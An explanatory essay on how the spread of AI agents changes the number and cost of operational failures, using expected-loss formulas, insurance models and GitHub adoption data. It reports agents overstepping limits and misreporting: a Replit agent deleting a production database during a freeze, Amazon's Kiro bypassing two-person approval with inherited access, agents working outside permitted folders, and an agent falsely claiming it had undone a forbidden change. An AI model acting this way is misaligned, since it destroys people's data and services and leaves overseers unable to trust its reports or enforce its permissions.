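# How the spread of AI agents in everyday software changes the number and cost of operational failures

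## What AI agents in everyday software are, and what counts as an operational failure

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things like run commands or edit records. Agents now work inside ordinary software. Developers have them fix bugs and configure servers, and companies let them look up customer accounts, cancel orders and pay refunds. Sometimes an agent deletes the wrong data, writes code that later takes a website down, or runs up an unexpected bill. Whether the number and cost of such failures grow as agents spread depends on what agents can access, how their work gets into live systems, and which mistakes count as failures.

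### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent of it, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, that carries out the actions the text requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It holds standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the folder it is working in, and the user's request.
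2. The model produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request. Bolin notes that its main output is usually the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, so the closing message ("I added the file you asked for") is often the least important thing it produces.

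Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes the same cycle as gathering context, acting and checking the result. If a user types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read those, edit them and run the tests again. The user specified none of these steps. The agent chooses each action based on earlier results, so it can recover from a wrong guess, but nobody can list beforehand everything it will do. The prompt also has a maximum length. When a session nears it, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If a developer typed "leave the configuration alone" an hour ago, the model may no longer receive that instruction, even if the developer is still relying on it.

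Autocomplete uses similar models without the loop. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes a tool that shows dimmed text at the cursor, which the developer can accept in full or in part, or ignore by typing on. A bad suggestion has no effect until the developer accepts it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of failures reported by users of coding tools, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) consider the move from suggestion to execution the primary source of the risks they found. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and programs that answer once from its definition of agents, because the model does not control the steps of the work.

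The boundary is less clear in practice. Claude Code can be set to ask before every file edit and command, or to let an automatic classifier block the actions it rates as risky and allow the rest without asking. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents by how much the system did between points of human involvement. They concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how its owner has set it up.

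### A coding task, from instruction to effect

Suppose a web shop miscalculates postage. A developer describes the fault in an "issue", or ticket, on GitHub, where the shop keeps its code, and assigns the issue to an agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary environment, where it can read the code, change it and run automated tests. It saves its changes on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main code alone. GitHub says the agent always opens a pull request when someone starts a task by assigning an issue. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main code.

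A colleague then reads the change in code review and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. After the merge, deployment puts the new version onto the production system, the live system that customers or staff depend on. Until then, the agent works on a test system, a copy where mistakes don't affect customers.

Other coding agents work much closer to production. Claude Code runs in the developer's terminal and can run any command the developer could. Its access depends on credentials, the passwords and keys that prove identity to a system, and on permissions, the rules about what the holder of those credentials may read or change. If the developer's laptop holds a key to the production database, the agent can alter that database without a pull request. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can undo the edits, but Anthropic states that this does not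 work for databases, outside services or deployments.

For those, recovery depends on backups, separate copies of the data that help only if they survive the accident. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the live data and the recovery data. An action's blast radius is how much of a system or business it can damage if it is wrong. Jarmak argues that the agent's actual capabilities set the blast radius, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of those capabilities.

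### A business task, from instruction to effect

Customer service looks simpler and has fewer barriers. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer service agents in simulated shops and help desks, each with a written policy the agent must follow. When a shopper asks to cancel an order, the agent has to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied an account number. It checks that the order is still "pending", asks which of two acceptable reasons applies, sets out the details of the cancellation and waits for an explicit yes. Then it calls a tool that changes the order's status to "cancelled" in the database, and the shop refunds the money, immediately if the customer paid by gift card and within five to seven business days otherwise. Changing a delivery address works in much the same way.

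In a real shop, the agent would edit the production record directly, without a branch or a deployment step. Only the customer checks the action, and a customer has little reason to object to a refund the shop does not owe.

The simulated airline's cancellation tool also doesn't check whether the airline's policy allows a cancellation. The policy allows one only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. These rules exist only as text in the agent's prompt, so if the model misapplies them, the database still accepts the cancellation. A programmer could write the checks into the tool, but would then have to maintain them there. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that this kind of work naturally produces: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished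 transactions and misread requests.

OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change data, whether the change can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also recommends that a person oversee order cancellations and large refunds until there is some confidence in the agent. This oversight restores part of the protection a pull request gives, but it takes up part of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

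### What counts as an operational failure

IT departments already define an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The definition comes from ITIL, a widely used framework for running computer services, and appears on pages such as the University of Florida's *Incident Management*. It works for an outage but fits badly when an agent erases a month of work that no service was using, or rents ten times the computing power a job needs.

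A wider definition of operational failure is more useful for agents. Here, an operational failure, or incident, is an unplanned event in ordinary use that interrupts a service, destroys or corrupts data, or wastes money. An agent-caused incident is one that would not have happened as it did without an action or output of an AI agent. People dispute the cause of particular incidents, but this test at least clarifies what they are disputing.

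Published studies use other definitions of failure, so their counts are not interchangeable. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 16,586 reports on the public issue trackers of coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They linked 411 to degraded systems and 170 to lost data, with some incidents in both groups, and most of these would count as operational failures. But the 547 also include code with security holes that had not yet hurt anyone. Wang and colleagues use an even broader definition, which covers any breakdown between a person and an agent that has bad consequences for people. Their first example is a chatbot that told a journalist it loved him, which was unpleasant for him but didn't interrupt anything.

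### Three routes to a failure

An agent can cause a failure most simply through a **direct wrong action**, a tool call that itself does the damage. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues describe another case from that year, in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly thirteen hours. In both cases, the agent's permissions mattered as much as its mistake, because an agent without that access could have made the same choice without breaking anything.

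Agents also produce **faulty work that someone releases later**. The agent only writes code or a configuration file, which does no harm until it runs in production. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web application and told it to add new code without changing what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. It also added a software library without checking that the library would run on the hosting service. The application crashed in production, and the developer had to make an emergency rollback to an earlier version. This crash came quickly, but a fault in code that runs only at the end of the financial year might not appear for months, and by then the people repairing it may not know that an agent wrote the code.

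The last route is **combined load**, in which many agents together send more requests than a shared service can handle, even if no single agent does anything wrong. An outage at GitHub on 17 August 2026 shows how extra load can bring down a shared service. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that traffic reached a new peak, that a critical component in one data centre failed to scale with it, and that the disruption lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. No change to code or settings had caused it. GitHub's monthly availability report adds that a bug in client software, which kept resending failed requests, sharply amplified the traffic. Monthly commits, the saved code changes that GitHub stores, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. GitHub did not say how much of this growth came from agents, so the outage is only weak evidence that agents overloaded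 the service that day.

The definition of an agent-caused incident is also hard to apply when an outage results from the combined load of many agents. Removing any one agent would not prevent the outage, but removing all of them might. The test therefore has to apply to the agents' requests as a group. Otherwise, no agent would count as a cause of an outage that the agents plainly produced together.

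### Hard cases

Suppose a developer asks an agent how to free space on a server. The agent inspects the disk and suggests a command, which the developer runs, deleting a folder of customer invoices. This is an agent-caused incident even though the agent changed nothing itself, because the definition covers outputs as well as actions and the invoices would have survived without that output. The developer is also a cause. Wang and colleagues include such cases in their study as "low autonomy", where the person takes part at each step, and they found all twelve of their failure types at both low and high autonomy. If the same command had come from a simple chatbot that answered once, the loss would still be an incident, but not an agent-caused one. This boundary is slightly arbitrary, but without it the count would include every piece of bad advice from a language model.

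Overspending is easier to classify as a failure but harder to notice. In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer told Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services, without warning about the cost. Everything worked, but six months later the developer found a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. This is not an incident under the ITIL definition, but it is under the wider one, with a loss of about $2,370. Al Hasan and Biswas use it as an example of their highest severity score. They classify only 2 of their 547 incidents as overspending, which may mean that such waste is rare, or that people seldom report a failure that leaves everything running. Spending is wasteful if it exceeds what a competent person would have spent on the same job,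 so a costly run that delivers what the user ordered at a fair price is not a failure.

Authorities differ on whether it counts as a failure when an agent deletes a test database and a script rebuilds it in two minutes. An older ITIL wording, quoted in O'Reilly's *Practical IT Service Management*, counts the failure of a component, such as one disk of a mirrored pair, even before it affects any service. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates AI incidents, which cause actual harm, from AI hazards, which could cause harm but have not. Wang and colleagues left out 52 candidate cases in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm.

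The OECD's distinction suits a question about cost. Test systems exist so that mistakes can happen without doing much harm, and if every mistake there counted as an incident, the firms that test most would look the most accident-prone. The deletion is still worth recording, because the same command with production credentials would have been a disaster, and a record of near misses helps in estimating how often agents err. If rebuilding the test database takes three engineers a day, the wasted wages make the deletion a small incident.

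### Why attacks are a separate subject

Security staff use "incident" in another sense. CWDS's *Incident Security and ITIL*, a glossary from a California state agency, defines a security incident as a violation or imminent threat of violation of security policy, and an ITIL incident as an unplanned interruption. Al Hasan and Biswas draw a similar distinction by defining operational safety in terms of unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use. Their definition excludes cases where a criminal tricks an agent into sending out customer data or an owner tells an agent to do harm.

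One reason to treat accidents and attacks separately is how expected loss is calculated. It is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the failure rate and the average cost of a failure. For accidents, it makes sense to ask how the failure rate changes as agents do more work. But attackers choose their targets and timing, and switch methods when one stops working, so the number of attacks can jump even if the agents' work hasn't changed.

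Intent distinguishes an accident from an attack, even when the technical event looks the same. Al Hasan and Biswas found 100 cases in which agents got around access controls or permission limits, some by working outside the folder the user had restricted them to. In a break-in, getting around those limits would be the attack itself, but these agents were doing ordinary work for their own users, so any damage that followed counts as an accident.

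## The argument that more deployment means more expected loss

The argument follows the reasoning an insurer would apply to a taxi firm. If the firm's cabs drive twice as far, it should expect about twice as many crashes unless the driving gets safer, and about twice the repair bill unless crashes get cheaper. For AI agents, the argument runs:

1. Agents do more work than before.
2. Each piece of work has some chance of causing an incident.
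3. That chance does not fall as fast as the amount of work grows.
4. The average cost of an incident does not fall enough to make up the difference.
5. Therefore, the expected loss from agents' work rises.

A firm's expected monthly loss is the average of all the losses it could have in a month, weighted by how likely each one is. A firm with an expected loss of $40,000 a month might lose nothing in March and $150,000 in April.

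### The formula

L = N × p × S

N is exposure, the amount of work agents do that could go wrong. p is the failure rate, the number of incidents per unit of exposure. S is severity, the average cost of one incident, and L is the expected loss.

Insurers use the same formula under other names. Werner and Modlin, in a standard textbook on insurance pricing, give the example of 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 insured units, a frequency of 5%. If the average claim costs $3,000, the insurer loses 5% × $3,000 = $150 per unit. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* derives this product by dividing total losses by exposure, then multiplying and dividing by the number of claims. The formula is therefore true by definition for past data, provided all three figures cover the same work and the same incidents.

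The estimated failure rate, p, depends on whether N is the number of tasks or the number of actions. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) advises insurers to pick a measure that relates directly to potential loss, responds when the risk changes, and is possible to determine. The number of tasks can fail to meet these criteria because tasks vary in length. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months. If a typical task grows from 50 actions to 100, and each action is as risky as before, the failure rate per task roughly doubles. A firm that counted actions would see N double and p stay the same. It would calculate the same loss as a firm that counted tasks, but the two would disagree about whether agents were becoming less reliable.

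For small changes, the percentage growth in L is roughly the sum of the percentage growth in N, p and S. If tasks rise by 10%, the failure rate falls by 4% and the average cost rises by 3%, expected loss grows by about 9% (multiplying gives 8.8%). Adding is inaccurate for large changes, so it is safer to multiply them. If the number of tasks grows sixfold and the failure rate halves, the number of incidents triples (6 × ½ = 3), a rise of 200%. Adding the 500% rise and the 50% fall would give 450%.

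### When multiplying averages is valid

A forecast of losses can be wrong even if the average number of claims and the average cost per claim are both accurate. *Connecting actuarial judgment to probabilistic learning techniques with graph theory* (2020) explains that expected total claims equal the expected number of claims times the expected cost given that number. Forecasters can use a plain average cost only if the number and the cost are independent, which they often aren't. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) examines property insurance for local governments from 2009 to 2011 and finds that a higher number of claims went with a lower cost per claim. Multiplying a typical government's number of claims by a typical government's cost per claim would therefore overstate the loss.

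Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's autonomy influences both how often claims occur and how much they cost. If the firms that give their agents the most authority have both more incidents and worse ones, multiplying the typical frequency by the typical cost would understate the loss rather than overstate it.

Changes in the mix of work cause a similar problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. A forecast based on last year's average across all three will be too low if this year's growth is mostly in finance, so a careful forecaster calculates N × p × S for each kind of work and adds up the results.

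The formula does not require failures to be independent. A hundred separate faults can have the same expected cost as one shared fault that ruins a hundred tasks at once, but the shared fault causes much larger losses in the month it occurs.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and cause one incident per 5,000 tasks. Each incident costs the firm $20,000. The table shows what happens when the firm gives the agents six times as many tasks.

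| Case | Tasks a month | Failure rate | Incidents a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | $40,000 |
| Six times the tasks | 60,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 12 | $240,000 |
| Six times the tasks, half the rate | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 | $120,000 |
| Six times the tasks, one sixth of the rate | 60,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 2 | $40,000 |

Although the agents are twice as reliable, their failures cost the firm three times as much as before. To keep losses from rising, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of tasks has grown, here to one incident per 30,000 tasks. If the average cost per incident changes too, the product of the multipliers for N, p and S has to be 1 or less. As long as the number of tasks keeps growing, the failure rate has to keep falling to hold the number of incidents level. If tasks double every year, for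 example, the failure rate has to halve every year.

The example also assumes that an incident in the 50,000 extra tasks costs as much as one in the original 10,000. If the extra tasks all run on test systems, where an incident wastes $500 of someone's time, the ten extra incidents cost $5,000. The total expected loss is then $45,000 rather than $240,000.

### Rare, very large losses

If 1% of incidents cost $2 million and the rest still cost $20,000, the average cost per incident almost doubles, to 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $39,800. With 60,000 tasks a month and one incident per 5,000 tasks, the expected monthly loss rises from $240,000 to $477,600.

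The firm might not notice this for years. At the original volume it has 24 incidents a year, and there is a 79% chance that none of them costs $2 million. In most years, it would therefore record an average cost of $20,000 per incident, half the true figure. At six times the volume it has 144 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one $2 million loss is about 76%. Because large losses now appear in most years, the firm may think incidents have become more severe when only their number has changed.

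Large losses also limit how much a lower failure rate reduces expected loss. If better agents prevent half of the $20,000 incidents and none of the $2 million ones, the number of incidents falls by almost half, but the expected loss falls by only a quarter. The average cost per incident rises to about $59,000 because the $2 million incidents make up a larger share of those that remain. Lowering the failure rate, p, can therefore raise the average cost, S, so forecasting them separately would be a mistake.

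Cyber insurance losses are similarly concentrated, although the claims include attacks. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far In 2026* (2026) reports that extortion made up 5.8% of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73% of losses. The average extortion claim therefore cost about 44 times as much as the average other claim. Losses involving outside vendors fell from 81.5% of the total in the first half of 2024 to 2.3% two years later. The report behind these figures attributes the fall to the absence of a widespread event, not to lower exposure.

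### Published models of agent losses

Several papers from 2026 apply this mathematics to agents. Trout and colleagues base a formula for insurance premiums on severity × probability × usage, then adjust for the system's design, the sector, the risk of many customers losing money at once, and the insurer's profit. They recommend measuring usage directly, for instance by counting calls to the model, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much its agents do. They suggest estimating probability by running the agent through realistic tests until insurers have enough claims to use instead.

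Xu and colleagues model one task at a time. Their expected loss is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here, p is the probability of a claim, and v measures how strongly the evidence ties the loss to the agent's actions. S is the cost of the incident, D is the deductible that the customer pays first, C is the most the insurer will pay, and ρ is the share of the remainder that the customer bears. E is the expected value of the bracketed expression. With a $5,000 deductible, a $1 million limit, no customer share and a clear link to the agent, a $20,000 incident gives a claim of $15,000, and a $2 million incident gives a claim of $1 million. The formula measures only the insurer's loss, so it leaves out part of the incident's cost.

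The paper's main result is that prices based on averages can be badly wrong for individual tasks. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, charging every customer of the same product the same price gave an average pricing error of about $17,700 per task. Prices that also took account of the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions cut the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not estimates of what agent failures typically cost.

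Predicting which real tasks will go wrong is harder. Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 recorded coding runs for danger, using features such as whether an action was reversible. Their score rated a bad run as more dangerous than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that adopt AI with and without insurance. All the reported runs use a multiplier of 12 for losses above a catastrophe threshold. The simulation can be used to explore the consequences of very large losses, but it gives no evidence of how common they are.

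None of these models is based on a long record of real agent claims. Xu and colleagues state that such claim histories do not yet exist, and Zhu recommends pricing by exposure and scenario for the same reason. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes the pricing of these losses as unsettled, partly because agents leave sparse records and can behave differently on the same task. The models therefore support the argument's structure but cannot show that its premises are true.

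### What would defeat each premise

The conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic. If N × p rises and S does not fall enough to offset this, L must rise. All four premises are empirical, and each could be false.

**Agents do more work.** This premise would be false if the amount of work they do fell, or if it only appeared to grow because the same work was counted in smaller pieces, such as three pull requests where there used to be one.

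**Each piece of work has some chance of causing an incident.** Refuting this premise would require showing that the relevant tasks cannot cause incidents. Xu and colleagues give read-only actions a loss of zero because such actions change nothing. That is too low under the definition used here, which also counts damage done by a person who follows an agent's bad advice.

A test with no failures is weak evidence that the risk is zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how behaviours that never appear in small tests emerge when a model handles far more requests. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all requests, where p is each request's own probability of failure. In the invented firm, a trial of 500 tasks has a 9.5% chance of producing an incident, but the first full month of 10,000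 tasks has an 86% chance. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below the break-even level of 1 in 30,000, the firm would need about 90,000 tasks without an incident.

**The failure rate does not fall as fast as the work grows.** This premise would be false if total incidents fell while work increased. Failure rates can fall sharply. Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia, where deaths dropped from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. At the later rate, hospitals could have treated ten times as many patients without any more deaths.

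Trout and colleagues compiled an index of AI incidents and an index of AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents rose to 3.77 times their starting level and usage to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. That is a large improvement, but far less than was needed to keep total incidents from rising. The incident index has only three yearly points and includes lawsuits, banned accounts and reports of abusive content, and most of the usage measures concern consumers. The data show that total incidents can rise while the rate falls, but they don't establish what has happened to accidents caused by agents.

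**The average cost does not fall enough.** This premise would be false if, for example, firms took away agents' access to production databases and most of the remaining incidents became cheap to fix. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting larger. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit over false AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But two notable cases don't show how the average is changing, and it can shrink while the largest loss grows.

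If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, if the number of incidents fell by 20% and their average cost doubled, the third premise would be false, but expected loss would still rise by 60%. Expected loss can also fall while the average cost rises. In anaesthesia, malpractice premiums fell substantially even though the average payment per paid claim rose.

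### Gross and net loss

Everything so far concerns gross loss, the total cost of the incidents that agents cause. Net loss is that total minus what incidents would have cost if people had done the same work. The two differ because people also delete the wrong files and release faulty code.

Suppose people fail once per 4,000 tasks, another invented figure. If agents take over 10,000 of their tasks a month, agent-caused incidents rise from zero to 2 a month, but the firm's total falls from 2.5 to 2. If the 10,000 tasks are new, such as tidying old code that nobody had time for, there were no human failures to remove, and the firm has 2 more incidents a month.

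Most deployments probably mix replacement of human work with new work. If agents do 60,000 tasks, of which 10,000 replace human work and 50,000 are new, they cause 12 incidents and prevent the 2.5 that people would have caused, a net increase of 9.5. The number of incidents stays the same when the share of replaced work equals the agents' failure rate divided by the human failure rate, which here is (1/5,000) ÷ (1/4,000), or 80%. Below that share, incidents rise even though agents are more reliable than people.

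That calculation assumes that agents' incidents cost the same as people's. If human incidents average $20,000 and agents' incidents average $39,800, moving all 10,000 tasks to agents raises the expected loss from $50,000 to $79,600, even though there are fewer incidents. The comparison therefore requires measuring the cost of human errors as well as their rate.

### More incidents, a higher failure rate and a worse outcome

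People who argue about agent failures often run together three claims:

- **There are more incidents.** This concerns N × p, and it can be true simply because agents do more.
- **There are more incidents per task.** This concerns p alone, and is closest to what people mean when they say agents are becoming less reliable.
- **The outcome is worse overall.** This depends on net loss and on the value of the work.

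The argument that more deployment means more expected loss does not depend on agents getting worse. In the invented example, incidents rise from 2 to 6 even though the failure rate halves. The rise in incidents does not show that agents are getting worse, nor does the lower failure rate show that the firm has less to worry about.

L alone is not enough to establish the third claim. Xu and colleagues consider automation worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. Suppose each task in the example saves $10 of labour and costs $3 to run and supervise. At one incident per 5,000 tasks and $20,000 per incident, the expected loss is $4 per task, which leaves an expected net gain of $3 per task. Going from 10,000 to 60,000 tasks a month raises the expected monthly loss from $40,000 to $240,000, but also the expected monthly net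 gain from $30,000 to $180,000.

With the rare $2 million incidents included, the expected loss is $7.96 per task, which turns the $3 gain into a net loss of 96 cents. The firm would then lose money on average with every task it added, although it might go years without a large incident to reveal this. If customers bear part of the damage, the firm's accounts can show a profit even when everyone together is worse off.

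## How widely agents are deployed and how much they may do

A count of exposure, N in the formula, can use firms, users, tasks or single actions as its unit. The choice matters because these quantities multiply:

actions = firms × users per firm × tasks per user × actions per task

In a hypothetical firm, ten employees each give an agent five tasks a day in January, and each task takes 20 actions. By December, a hundred employees each give it ten tasks a day, and each task takes 40 actions. Over the year, the number of users has grown tenfold, daily tasks twentyfold, and daily actions fortyfold.

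| Unit | January | December | Growth | Fall in incidents per unit that keeps the total level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Users | 10 | 100 | 10 times | 90% |
| Tasks a day | 50 | 1,000 | 20 times | 95% |
| Actions a day | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 times | 97.5% |

A survey of whether firms use agents would show no change here, even though the agent does forty times as much. Counting actions makes most sense when a single action can do damage, such as editing customer records. For code that goes through review, it is usually better to count merged pull requests, because the agent's earlier attempts never reach production.

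Measures of actual use also grow at different rates. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that in March, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counted six agent hours for every employee hour by August. These figures show how far exposure can grow inside one company, but most firms are probably well behind, because Anthropic sells agents and has rebuilt its work around them.

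### Pull requests on GitHub

The most useful count of agents' tasks across firms comes from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). They opened 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that activity picked up around June. GitHub mentions better models, better tools and more agents running in the cloud, but does not attribute the rise to any one of them.

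Agents' failure rate per pull request would have had to fall by 83% in six months to keep the number of incidents level after the sixfold rise in pull requests. In the index that Trout and colleagues compiled, incidents per unit of usage took two years to fall by about 80%.

The 83% could be too high, because GitHub counts all the pull requests that agents open, including those never merged. Rojas puts merged pull requests from all sources at 1.3 billion for the year to 30 September, or about 108 million a month. Agents therefore opened about as many pull requests in September as everyone on GitHub merged in an average month, and many of them were probably never merged. If merged agent pull requests only tripled, the break-even fall would be 67%.

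However, about 87% of agent-started pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. Changing several files gives the reviewer more to check and can break more things at once. But the gap is small, and the number of files is a weak measure of how risky the edits are.

The shares also give a rough idea of whether agents are replacing human work or adding to it. If the 110 million agent pull requests in September were just over 40% of the total, the total was about 270 million, compared with about 108 million in March. Pull requests with no detected agent would then have risen from about 90 million to about 160 million. If agents had only taken over work that people used to do, that number should have fallen. Some of the rise may come from agents that GitHub failed to detect, but that would mean agent pull requests grew even faster than the detected count.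 Much of the agents' work on GitHub therefore looks like additional work, for which there are few human failures to subtract from the agents' own.

Growth over a full year may have been much larger. Claw Times (2026), citing a report by The Information, gives about 4 million agent pull requests for September 2025 and more than 17 million for March 2026. The March number is consistent with GitHub's data, since a sixth of 110 million is about 18 million. If the September number is also right, agent pull requests grew about 27-fold in a year, and the break-even fall for that period is 96%. The September number reached Claw Times third-hand, so it deserves less weight than GitHub's own data.

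### Why GitHub calls its figure a floor

GitHub counts a pull request as agent-started only if it can detect the agent. An agent may leave a trace by opening the pull request from its own account or by adding a line to a commit that names it as co-author. A configuration file with instructions for agents is also a trace, but it shows only that someone has set up an agent in the repository, not which changes the agent made.

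Coding agents leave traces in different places. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a census of 180 million repositories in which OpenAI's Codex left 814,522 traces in pull requests and only 843 in commits, so a researcher who looked only at commits would miss nearly all of Codex's work. Claude Code had the reverse pattern, with 5,137 traces in pull requests and 850,157 in commits. Part of the reason is squash merging, a common method that combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can remove the line that named the agent.

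Users can also turn the traces off. Codex adds its co-author line by default, but Vaughan (2026) shows in *Agentic Very Much* that a developer can remove it by leaving one setting blank. A developer who copies an agent's code into their own commit leaves no trace. These errors all make agents look less common than they are, so a count of detected agents is a minimum. This holds for pull requests but not for lines of code, because a pull request counts as agent-started even if a person later rewrote most of it.

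Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an outside count that tracks public code on GitHub, found a similar result, with agent markings on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to 27 September. GitHub also has access to private repositories, so the two figures need not match.

Agents' share is much smaller in the software that other software depends on most. Nesbitt's *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages and found that the share of commits declaring AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The research firm RedMonk found less than 1% in fifteen large projects during the first half of 2026, but it looked for two kinds of trace, while Nesbitt looked for four. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an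 agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across a million repositories of critical open-source code.

The 5% and 40% figures differ partly because one counts commits and the other counts pull requests, and partly because they were measured months apart. The rest of the gap probably reflects where people use agents. A new hobby project can accept whatever an agent writes, whereas the maintainers of a library that thousands of companies rely on have reason to be careful. Multiplying GitHub's total by the cost of a fault in a critical library would therefore exaggerate the expected loss. But the agent share in critical packages grew about elevenfold in eleven months, so it may not stay low.

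### Agents in business software

Outside programming, there is less evidence, and terms are used more loosely. A firm that "uses AI agents" may be testing one with a few employees or using one to answer every customer who writes in. Pilots and live agents should be counted separately, because a pilot exposes only a small group or a test copy to mistakes, while a live agent can expose the whole business.

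Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their companies' AI programmes, and 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a company that sells communications software. Sinch questioned 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and found that 62% of the enterprises already had agents in production. Neither survey shows how much work the agents do.

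Atlassian, the maker of the project-tracking program Jira, runs a connector that lets outside agents such as Claude read and change its customers' records. More than a million people use it every month, and 44% of them work outside software teams. Their agents make over five million tool calls each working day, or about five per monthly user. Nearly a third of the calls write data, for instance by creating a work item or changing its status.

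That comes to about 1.6 million changes to business records every working day, through one connector from one company. At a hypothetical rate of one harmful change per 100,000, there would be 16 harmful changes a day. Most would cost little to fix, since a wrong status in Jira inconveniences a colleague but seldom stops a business. Atlassian published these numbers to promote the product, but they come from actual use, so they are better evidence of exposure than executives' plans.

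In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of the agent tool calls that Anthropic sampled from customers who build on its models. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each made up no more than a few percent. Counting tasks instead of tool calls would lower coding's share somewhat and raise customer service's, because a coding agent may edit files dozens of times in one task, while a customer service agent would finish a task in three or four calls.

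Many agents connect to other software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage*, a study of 177,436 public MCP tools classed 67% as software development tools, and these made up 90% of downloads. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in a year the number of public tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

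The number of tools grew about 35-fold and downloads about 175-fold, far more than any count of completed work did. Neither figure measures exposure well. Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from public listings in May 2026 and notes that such a count shows what developers have made available, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Downloads are a little closer to use, but a downloaded tool may make anywhere from no changes to a million.

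### How long agents work without a person

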